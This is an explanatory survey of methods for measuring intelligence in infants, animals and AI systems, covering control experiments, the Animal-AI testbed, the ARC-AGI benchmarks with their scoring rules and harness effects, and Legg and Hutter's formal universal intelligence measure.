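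Researchers can study what infants expect by measuring how long they look at a scene. Infants gradually lose interest in a scene that repeats, and they tend to look longer at one that departs from what they expect. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman showed infants a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. Then they placed a box where the rising screen would hide it. In one event the screen stopped when it reached the box, and in the other it swung through the full half circle, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already lost interest in that movement.

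The infants might have looked longer simply because the screen moved further. The researchers therefore ran a control with the box beside the screen, out of its way, where a preference for longer movements should also have shown up. The control supported the original interpretation, that infants as young as five months expected the hidden box to stop the screen.

That conclusion is narrower than "infants understand objects". Looking times don't show whether an infant could use this expectation to find a toy, and a further control may reveal another explanation. Mitchell describes a case where this seems to have happened. In 2007, researchers showed infants a puppet struggling up a hill, a second puppet that pushed it up, and a third that pushed it down. Infants mostly reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that they prefer helpful behaviour. In 2012, another team noticed that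 the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When the climber bounced in both scenes, infants chose each puppet about equally often. The first study's lead author disputed the new experiments in 2015. A replication by 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper.

Detour tasks can test object permanence in animals that move about. The animal sees food behind a barrier and must move away from the food to get around the barrier. If the barrier is opaque, the animal can't see the food during the detour. An animal that completes the detour may remember the food, but it may also have learned that food tends to be behind barriers. Using two barriers and varying which one hides the food would help distinguish these explanations, since the learned habit would lead the animal to the right barrier only half the time.

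### Competence and performance

Infants who failed the search task may still have had the competence to pass it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, while panic can make a competent student perform badly.

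Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, used this distinction to argue for "species-fair" comparisons, in which neither side fails because of a limitation unrelated to the ability being compared. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction, readily asking whether a success was due to a trick but seldom asking whether a failure was due to something irrelevant. They call the tendency to treat every failure as a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight", one of the two kinds of anthropocentric bias they describe.

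Hu and Frank (2024) tested grammar by asking language models which was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also measured directly which sentence the models gave the higher probability. The models often did better on the direct measure, so a model may follow a grammatical rule without being able to answer a question about it, much as a child can speak correctly before knowing what a verb is.

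Unequal preparation can have the same effect. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. The examples may have taught the models something besides showing them the task, but so may the people's training.

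A model may also fail because it lacks computing time. Many models fail problems when they must answer at once but solve them when they can write out intermediate steps. The extra steps need not be in words. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can repeat an internal computation before it answers. In one item, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars "had to get larger jars" because something was too big, and the model had to identify what. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

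The second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that a model which solves a problem differently from people has not really solved it. Millière and Rathkopf instead judge competence by how general the model's method is. They would consider a network competent at addition if its method worked for numbers it had never seen, even if no person used that method, but not if it only looked up memorised sums. They consider the objection that human thought must be the standard because it is our only undisputed example of thinking in language. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but as a guide to what to look for rather than as conditions that a model must satisfy.

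A weakness of this account is that almost any failure can be blamed on an auxiliary demand. For example, researchers have disagreed over letter puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, how should *pqrs* change?" In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including these puzzles. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then gave people and several GPT models the same kind of puzzle with a scrambled alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models could not make analogies robustly. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do poorly without software tools.

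To support a reply like that, someone has to remove the demand and keep the rest of the task the same. If a model solves the scrambled puzzles once it is given each letter's position, counting was probably the obstacle. If it still fails, that explanation is much less plausible. Cronbach and Meehl's requirement of new data after a failed prediction applies here too.

### The Animal-AI testbed

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) brought many of these tasks into a simulated arena, where a computer-controlled agent moves around and collects food. Its developers noted that AI systems are usually tested on tasks drawn from the same source as their training tasks. Entrants in the accompanying competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, had to train an agent without knowing the test tasks, which made the competition a kind of transfer test.

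The tests fell into ten categories. In the simplest, the agent had to fetch food it could see. Others involved choosing between foods, getting around obstacles, avoiding dangerous areas, spatial reasoning and coping with changes in how the arena looked. The remaining four were object permanence, numerosity, causal reasoning and internal modelling, in which the agent had to keep going when the lights went out. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting testbed of 900 tasks and a later version of the arena, and reports tests of newer agents such as Dreamer-v3 in that version.

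According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), even the best AI agents did significantly worse than a child in every category except food retrieval, internal modelling and numerosity. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 AI agents. The two groups performed similarly at basic navigation, but the agents were worse at detours and object permanence. Both did badly at using tools.

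These results describe agents of that period, most of which had been trained only in simulated arenas. A six-year-old has years of experience with real walls and hidden toys, so the comparison shows what each could do at the time but not how well each would learn from the same experience. The category scores are more useful than a total would be because they show that agents that could steer towards food had trouble when the food was hidden or the route led away from it.

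Researchers have also tested language models in the arena. In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (2024), Mecattaf and colleagues gave models that process images a view of the arena and let them write commands to move around. The problems therefore didn't involve language, but the models still had to use it to respond. They could complete some tasks without further training, but children outperformed them.

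*CheeseBench* (2026) tests AI models with experiments designed for rodents. Each task follows a published procedure. The model gets no task-specific instructions and its only feedback is a numerical reward, so, like a rodent, it has to find out what earns the reward. The comparison with rodents is approximate because the rodent scores come from earlier publications, not from animals tested under the same conditions.

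### Transitive inference in a language model

Rane and colleagues applied their own advice to transitive inference, which means inferring "A is bigger than C" from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C". Researchers have tested primates, birds and insects on it, and most pass, according to Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically*.

In the animal version, the experimenter puts several stimuli in a hidden order, say A to G, presents only neighbouring pairs, and rewards the animal for choosing the earlier stimulus. A is always right and G always wrong, so an animal could choose A over G by remembering which is rewarded more often. The informative pairs are those from the middle, such as B and F. Each has been right in half of its trials, so an animal that only compares reward rates has no reason to prefer B, while one that has worked out the order will choose it.

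Even this result has rival explanations. Allen (2006) noted that researchers had refined associative accounts to fit the usual five-item version of the task, though it was unclear whether these accounts would extend to something like a large primate hierarchy. The same behaviour can have different causes within one species. Researchers at Drake University found that damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, impaired performance only in pigeons that weren't relying on how often each item had been rewarded.

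Rane and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, several versions of the problem. The draft reports these accuracies:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three-item question in words | 100% |
| Animal names listed from largest to smallest | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animal names listed in the wrong order | 78% |
| Neighbouring pairs with "correct" or "incorrect" as feedback | 40% |

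The results with random strings show that GPT-4o did not need information about animals' sizes to answer most questions correctly. The results with the wrongly ordered list show that this information could interfere with its answers. The last version did not use "bigger than". GPT-4o was given each of six neighbouring pairs of words ten times, learned them within a few trials, and then scored at about chance on new pairs. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a generalisable ability to make transitive inferences.

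That conclusion is too strong. In the versions with words, the answer follows from the premises, but in the feedback version it follows only if the solver assumes that the seven words have a single ranking. Feedback on neighbouring pairs doesn't establish this. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock does not beat paper. GPT-4o may have been unable to make the inference, or it may not have assumed a ranking. Telling it that a ranking exists, without revealing it, would help to separate these explanations. The draft is also unclear about which pairs were tested. It says that the test left out the end words, but it reports pairs up to six steps apart, and in a list of seven only the two end words are that far apart.

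Rane and colleagues acknowledge the view that language models are too different from animals for such comparisons to be worthwhile, but reply that comparative psychologists already study very different kinds of animals. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) likewise urges researchers on AI cognition to learn from comparative psychologists. This is a good reason to adopt the controls, which only test for other explanations of the behaviour, but a weaker reason to adopt the tasks, because a task that isolates an ability in pigeons may not isolate it in a language model.

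Mitchell's *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026) gives similar advice. In her lecture she emphasized repeating other people's experiments and publishing negative results. She complained that AI conferences, where most such research appears, tend to dismiss this work as "incremental". The infant study took 17 years and several rival teams to reach its present state, and few AI models stay in use that long. Researchers who want to test a model this thoroughly will have to run the controls much faster or keep old models available.

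## Abstract puzzles and games without instructions

Animal researchers design tasks that a subject can work out for itself. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet used the same idea to build a test for machines, a set of coloured-grid puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as generally capable as a person. Two harder versions followed, and the latest consists of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

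### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which introduced the puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system knows before it starts a task, whether from evolution or from a programmer. Experience is what it has seen of the task while learning. Generalising is difficult when the test situations are unlike those the system has practised on.

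Chollet's own formula weights tasks by their value and measures each quantity by algorithmic complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that does a job. Without those refinements, and for systems that all reach the same level of skill, it comes to

intelligence = the average over tasks of G ÷ (P + E)

where G is the difficulty of generalising, P the priors and E the experience. Suppose two programs reach the same score on a task with G = 0.6. One started with P = 0.1 and needed E = 0.2, which gives 2. The other started with P = 0.5 and needed E = 0.7, which gives 0.5. They are equally skilled, but by this definition the first is four times as intelligent.

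Chollet separated skill from intelligence because developers can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent. They can write the solution into the program, as in the 960-line IQ-test program, or supply enormous amounts of practice. A system that plays Go better than any person may have needed far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. Its skill at Go is little evidence of how it would cope with a game it had never played.

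The definition is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody knows how to add up the relevant experience in its training data. Chollet designed his puzzles to keep both P and E small, so that nobody has to calculate them. Each puzzle differs from the others and comes with only a few examples. The solver is supposed to need only "core knowledge", a psychologists' term for the basic grasp of objects, space and purposeful action that people have from infancy. Chollet is referring to work by Elizabeth Spelke, one of the researchers behind the drawbridge experiment.

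### A small grid puzzle

Here is a made-up puzzle in the ARC format. Each number stands for a colour, with 0 for black.

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test

0 2 0    0 2 0     0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 4    ? ? ?
0 0 0 -> 0 2 0     3 0 0 -> 3 0 0     0 0 0 -> ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 2 0     0 0 0    3 0 0     0 5 0    ? ? ?
```

After the first example, at least three rules are possible: colour the middle column, colour whichever column contains the coloured cell, or extend the coloured cell down to the edge. The second example rules out the first two, because the coloured column is on the left and its top cell stays black. In the test grid, the 4 therefore extends down the right-hand column. The 5 is already at the bottom, so it stays as it is. The answer is 0 0 4, 0 0 4 and 0 5 4, reading row by row from the top.

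Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and their rules are usually less obvious. The format resembles the Raven-type matrices, but each puzzle has its own rule and the solver has to build the answer instead of choosing it from a list.

### From static grids to games

The first version of ARC remained difficult for years. In 2020, the winner of a public competition with 913 teams solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles, using a program that tried out combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) reported in *ARC Prize 2024* that the best score on the private set rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during that year's competition. Some of the new methods continued training a model during the test, using the examples in each puzzle.

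At the end of 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so well on the first version of ARC-AGI that the benchmark's makers needed a harder one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop to run the benchmarks and competitions, describes this history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It argues that language models had done badly for years because they could only recall and blend patterns from their training data, and that they first became able to handle new patterns when they could reason during the test.

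ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grid format of the first version but combines rules in harder ways. The solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or notice that a shape in one part of the grid is a symbol for what to do elsewhere. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, and the foundation kept only those that people could solve. They took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. The winners of the 2025 competition scored 24 percent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that commercial systems did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 37.6 percent at $2.20 a puzzle and a system from the company Poetiq, which used Gemini 3 Pro and repeatedly revised its own programs, scoring 54 percent at $30. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent.

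Some of that rise may come from practice. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the standard ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation concluded that the model's training had included a lot of ARC data. Developers can benefit from practice even without the hidden puzzles, because a model can invent millions of similar ones, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning. In Chollet's terms this increases E, so a high score obtained that way is weaker evidence of intelligence.

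ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or select a cell, though each game allows only some of these actions. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to explore, form an idea of how the game works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions do not help.

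The designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to keep the games from resembling existing video games. They considered two of their own games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. Except in the easy opening levels, a player choosing moves at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

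### What "100 percent for humans" means

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game without instructions, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The benchmark has 135 games: 25 public ones for demonstration, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for the competition.

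The statement that humans solve 100 percent of the games therefore means at least two people in ten solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score on the public games at 48 percent, using the foundation's records and scoring rule.

That rule rewards economy as well as success. The score for a completed level is

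S = (h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the human baseline. To get h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle, or just above the middle if the number is even. People who failed the level do not count. S can go no higher than 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut cannot distort the result.

Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, and the score is the weighted sum of the level scores divided by 15. Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions on every level. A system completes the first four levels in 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions and fails the last, so its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0. The weighted sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.25, or 2.5, and the game's score is about 17 percent. A system that completed the first four levels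 in 10 actions each and failed the last would score about 67 percent.

A system can thus score low despite a good deal of success, and its score is not comparable to scores on the first two versions, which give the share of puzzles solved. Scores also depend on the details of the scoring rule. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original baseline was the second-best of the ten people and the cap was 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 percent at launch. After the foundation revised its paper in April, the model's published score was 0.50 percent.

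Only moves in the game count as actions, and a system may reason for any length of time between them. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a system needs, which fits Chollet's definition. It doesn't measure how much computation or prior training the system used.

### Scores from March to November 2026

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the July record of 30.16 percent. GPT-6 Astra followed in early September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for it, obtained with different harnesses (the software that supplies a model's inputs, tools and memory during a test). ARC Prize's *Results* lists the later scores, up to 20 November 2026. It does not give the harness, but its 99.95 percent for GPT-6 matches the higher of Astra's two results.

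| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
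| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

No leading model could play ARC-AGI-3 in March, and by November the benchmark no longer separated the leading models, though it still separated others. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, a model can solve static puzzles without being able to explore a game, at least in the set-up that ARC Prize used for Inkling 2 Small.

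It is less clear whether the leaders improved at learning in general. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games, though there is no evidence that it trained on the test games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on games of the same genre. ARC Prize attributed the improvement on its own benchmark to stronger reasoning. Both explanations may be partly right.

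### One model, two scores

A language model has no memory between requests, so at each turn a program has to send it the current state of the game and any history it is meant to use. The two harnesses differ in what they send.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It shows the model a record of the game and the notes the model chose to write, but discards its private reasoning after every move. In the version OpenAI examined in July, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that each company built for its own models. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning between turns and summarizes long records instead of cutting them off.

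Astra's scores depended much more on the harness than on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. Across effort settings, scores vary by 45 points with the Standard harness and by about three with the Provider Adapter. One plausible reason is that a model that loses its reasoning after each move must work out the game again from its notes, and more effort helps it do that. This does not explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. OpenAI saw something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with the same two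 features, while it wrote a sixth as much text.

The Standard score measures how well a model plays when it has to rely on its own notes, much as a person with severe amnesia might rely on a diary. Every model gets the same treatment, so the scores are comparable, but they reflect both how well a model learns a game and how well it writes notes for a reader who has forgotten everything else. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model learns a game with the memory arrangements its developers trained it to use.

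The Provider Adapter result is the fairer comparison with humans, because the people who set the human baseline remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. With that harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The Standard result is better for comparing two companies' models, provided the shared interface does not suit one company's models better. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute on this point. It was unclear whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

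Many people mistakenly compared scores across the columns. The widely repeated contrast between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent mixed the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own earlier coverage made this mistake. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent.

Strictly, each of these scores belongs to a system, because a model cannot play a long game without something to carry its history forward. We can still ask what each part of the system contributed. In an earlier experiment, the harness clearly supplied the solution. Researchers at Duke University built it after studying three of the public games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 on a variant of one game without the harness and 97.1 percent with it, but on another game it scored 0 with or without the harness.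 Some of the ability shown in the first game therefore came from the researchers.

The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games. OpenAI designed its memory features for general use, and Astra still had to discover every rule and goal. It therefore seems right to credit the model with the learning, and to regard the lost memory in the Standard harness as the kind of obstacle Millière and Rathkopf describe, which lowers performance without showing a lack of competence. Chollet similarly accepts general settings that any user can switch on, but rejects harnesses custom-made for the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are reported.

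A score also leaves out cost. Astra scored 99.9 percent at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The human testers cost about $13 a game, before small bonuses for success.

### Are these tests free of language?

The puzzles and games contain no language, but a language model typically receives them as text, in rows of numbers like those in the small puzzle above, rather than as pictures. The instructions for ARC-AGI-3 are also in English, although they contain little more than a statement that the model is playing a game and should try to win.

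The reasoning may be verbal too. Models write out their thoughts before acting, and Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. In one game it recorded its position as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and in another it wrote out a sequence of parts to extend and retract. Astra used language throughout by Arkoudas and Batzoglou's broad definition, which counts algebra as language. A person playing the same game may also talk silently to themselves. The designers have removed the need to know particular words or facts. This reduces the advantage of having read a great deal, but it does not show that a model can think without symbols.

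Presenting a puzzle as text also changes the problem. A person looking at a picture sees at once that a red square is inside a blue frame. A model reading the grid as rows of numbers has to reconstruct the shapes, but it gets each cell's colour exactly.

Beger and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* They used ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles in the same format, grouped around concepts such as "inside" and "above". They gave models the puzzles as text and as images, and asked for the answer grid and the rule in words. They judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's author had intended, a different one that happened to fit the examples, or wrong.

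With text, some models matched people's accuracy, but the models' rules captured the intended concept much less often. In the small puzzle above, a model might have used some regularity in the digits to get the right answer without any idea of "downwards". With images, accuracy fell sharply, but many of the rules were still correct, and the models often failed to apply them to the grid. Scoring only the answers therefore overestimated the models' ability to abstract from text and underestimated their ability to abstract from images.

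Those models date from 2025, so the sizes of the differences are out of date. The method is still useful, but a model's stated rule may not be how it arrived at its answer, and asking for the rule in words brings language back into a test designed to avoid it. An unintended rule is also not always worse than the intended one. If both fit all the examples, a solver who picks the unintended rule has made no logical error. A new puzzle on which the two rules give different answers would be a fairer check, like the transfer tests in animal research.

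### Newly invented games

A game stops being new to an AI system once developers have trained the system on it or on similar games. Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, propose suites of games that designers keep renewing by changing the underlying rules as well as the appearance. They are interested in how quickly a player builds a "world model", an internal picture of how the game works that lets it predict the effects of its actions, and in how it revises that picture when a prediction fails.

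In *AI GameStore* (2026), Ying and colleagues went further and proposed testing AI on all the games that people design for other people. Language models, with human supervision, produced 100 playable games adapted from popular app store titles, and the team compared seven models with human players. On most of the games, the best models scored less than 10 percent of the human average. The models tested were those available at the beginning of 2026, before ARC-AGI-3 scores rose.

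The GameStore and ARC-AGI-3 have opposite weaknesses. The GameStore adapts best-selling games, which represent what people actually play, but a model may have read guides to the originals. ARC-AGI-3's designers avoid existing games, so prior reading helps less, but their games represent only what one small studio thought of. Replacing the games with new ones would help with both problems, as long as the new games aren't so similar that practice on the old ones is enough.

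### Made by hand and calibrated on people

José Hernández-Orallo, who has spent much of his career studying how to measure machine intelligence, objects that people design most ARC items by hand and that the makers calibrate difficulty on human performance. In *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), he adds that the test does not actually use Chollet's formal theory, and that the makers have had to redesign it each time a version was saturated. He would prefer a scale on which an item's difficulty follows from its own structure, regardless of who tries to solve it.

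ARC Prize responds that it wants to measure what it calls the "residual gap" between AI and people. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the standard has to be human, and new versions are to be expected as the gap changes. Human testing also guards against games that are impossible or merely obscure. Although the studio designs the games by hand, it does use some automatic checks. One compares the length of a joint solution to two games with that of two separate solutions, which is an informal use of the same theory. But this check measures how different the games are, not how difficult they are.

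The reply is convincing as far as the stated aim goes, because we can't test whether a machine still falls short of people at something they find easy without finding out what they find easy. Hernández-Orallo's objection matters more once the machine no longer falls short. The foundation admitted only games that at least two people in ten could finish, so none of them is beyond people, and the total score is capped at 100 percent. A system that learned every game in half the moves GPT-6.2 needs would get the same score.

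ARC Prize does not claim that a perfect score proves AGI. It notes that the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of what people have to learn. For the next version, it is considering how to test open-ended innovation, where there may be no human solution to use as a baseline for counting moves.

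## Formal definitions of intelligence for any kind of agent

ARC-AGI-3's designers relied on people to decide which games to include and how many moves a good player needs. A definition of intelligence that doesn't mention people would avoid this dependence and could apply to an animal, a person or a machine that outperforms everyone. Several proposed definitions use algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the computer programs that can produce it.

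The most influential formal definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began with an informal definition that they thought captured what many others had in common: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and acts, and an environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a game of chess.

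### Rewards in place of instructions

An examiner can explain the goal of a task to a person, but this doesn't work well even with a dog or a cat. Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition of intelligence to assume language, so they used rewards instead, as animal trainers do. At each step, the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how good its situation is. Its goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what it must do to achieve this differs between environments.

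In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, another guess may be better, and a good player will notice this after some rounds and switch. The definition treats the player, whether a person or a program, as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.

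### The measure term by term

Legg and Hutter's formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent π (pi), and μ (mu) is an environment. The sum Σ covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments include games of chance, and there is no limit to how complex they can be.

V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ. Adding up rewards requires deciding how much early rewards count relative to late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per round. The first leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by about 900 to 936 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment sets the relative value of early and late rewards.

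K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long string of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can print it. In the formula, each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

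The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight to reward agents for following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but gives 58 for k = 5. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity.

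*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. One can accept simplicity as a guide to what to believe and still doubt that simple problems should dominate a score. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts about a million times as much as one with 30 bits. Complexity also isn't the same as difficulty, as Legg and Hutter point out. An elaborate environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

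Here is the calculation for two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits. Agent A's expected rewards in them are 0.9 and 0.1, and agent B's are 0.5 and 1.0.

Υ(A) = 2⁻² × 0.9 + 2⁻⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 0.228

Υ(B) = 2⁻² × 0.5 + 2⁻⁵ × 1.0 ≈ 0.156

B earns more reward in total, but A has the higher Υ because it does better in the simpler environment, which counts eight times as much. Similarly, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would have a very low Υ because it played one complex game superbly but could do nothing in the simplest environments.

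Legg and Hutter deliberately left the amount of computation an agent uses out of their definition. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Unlike Chollet's definition, theirs also doesn't deduct for what an agent knew beforehand, so an agent with ready-made solutions to many simple environments would get full credit for them.

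### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine, and it can be any universal machine, meaning one that can run every possible program given enough time and memory. If a machine has a built-in instruction for some environment, a very short program can describe that environment.

This matters little for many uses of Kolmogorov complexity. Any universal machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so changing machines adds at most the length of the translator, whatever the program describes. A difference of three bits is negligible for a string with a complexity of a million bits. But it changes an environment's weight in Υ by a factor of eight. Suppose that on another machine the two environments swap complexities, so that the first has 5 bits and the second has 2:

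Υ(A) = 2⁻⁵ × 0.9 + 2⁻² × 0.1 ≈ 0.053

Υ(B) = 2⁻⁵ × 0.5 + 2⁻² × 1.0 ≈ 0.266

B now scores higher, although neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that such reversals were possible but expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

The problem affects even AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and the most intelligent agent according to Υ. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all environments with the same weights as in Υ. No computer can run it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if it uses the same reference machine that is used to calculate Υ.

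The proof uses a slightly different version of Υ. It takes AIXI's first action and defines an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99 percent of the total weight. With that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

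Leike and Hutter also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores as close as you like to the maximum under some choice of reference machine. For the agent that does nothing, that machine gives most of the weight to an environment that permanently withdraws all reward as soon as the agent acts.

An agent may not correct such a bias by learning. A program that only predicts a sequence gets feedback on every prediction, so a badly chosen machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. But if AIXI starts out expecting permanent punishment for every action but one, it may never try another action and get evidence against this expectation.

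Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that could be used to exclude the rigged ones. Markus Müller looked for machines that other machines can simulate easily, and proved that his method gives no answer. Requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one still leaves the standard to be chosen. Rigged machines can also meet this requirement, because their translators can be quite short. One of them, which makes AIXI stick to a given policy as long as it expects a reward above 0.01, needs only seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

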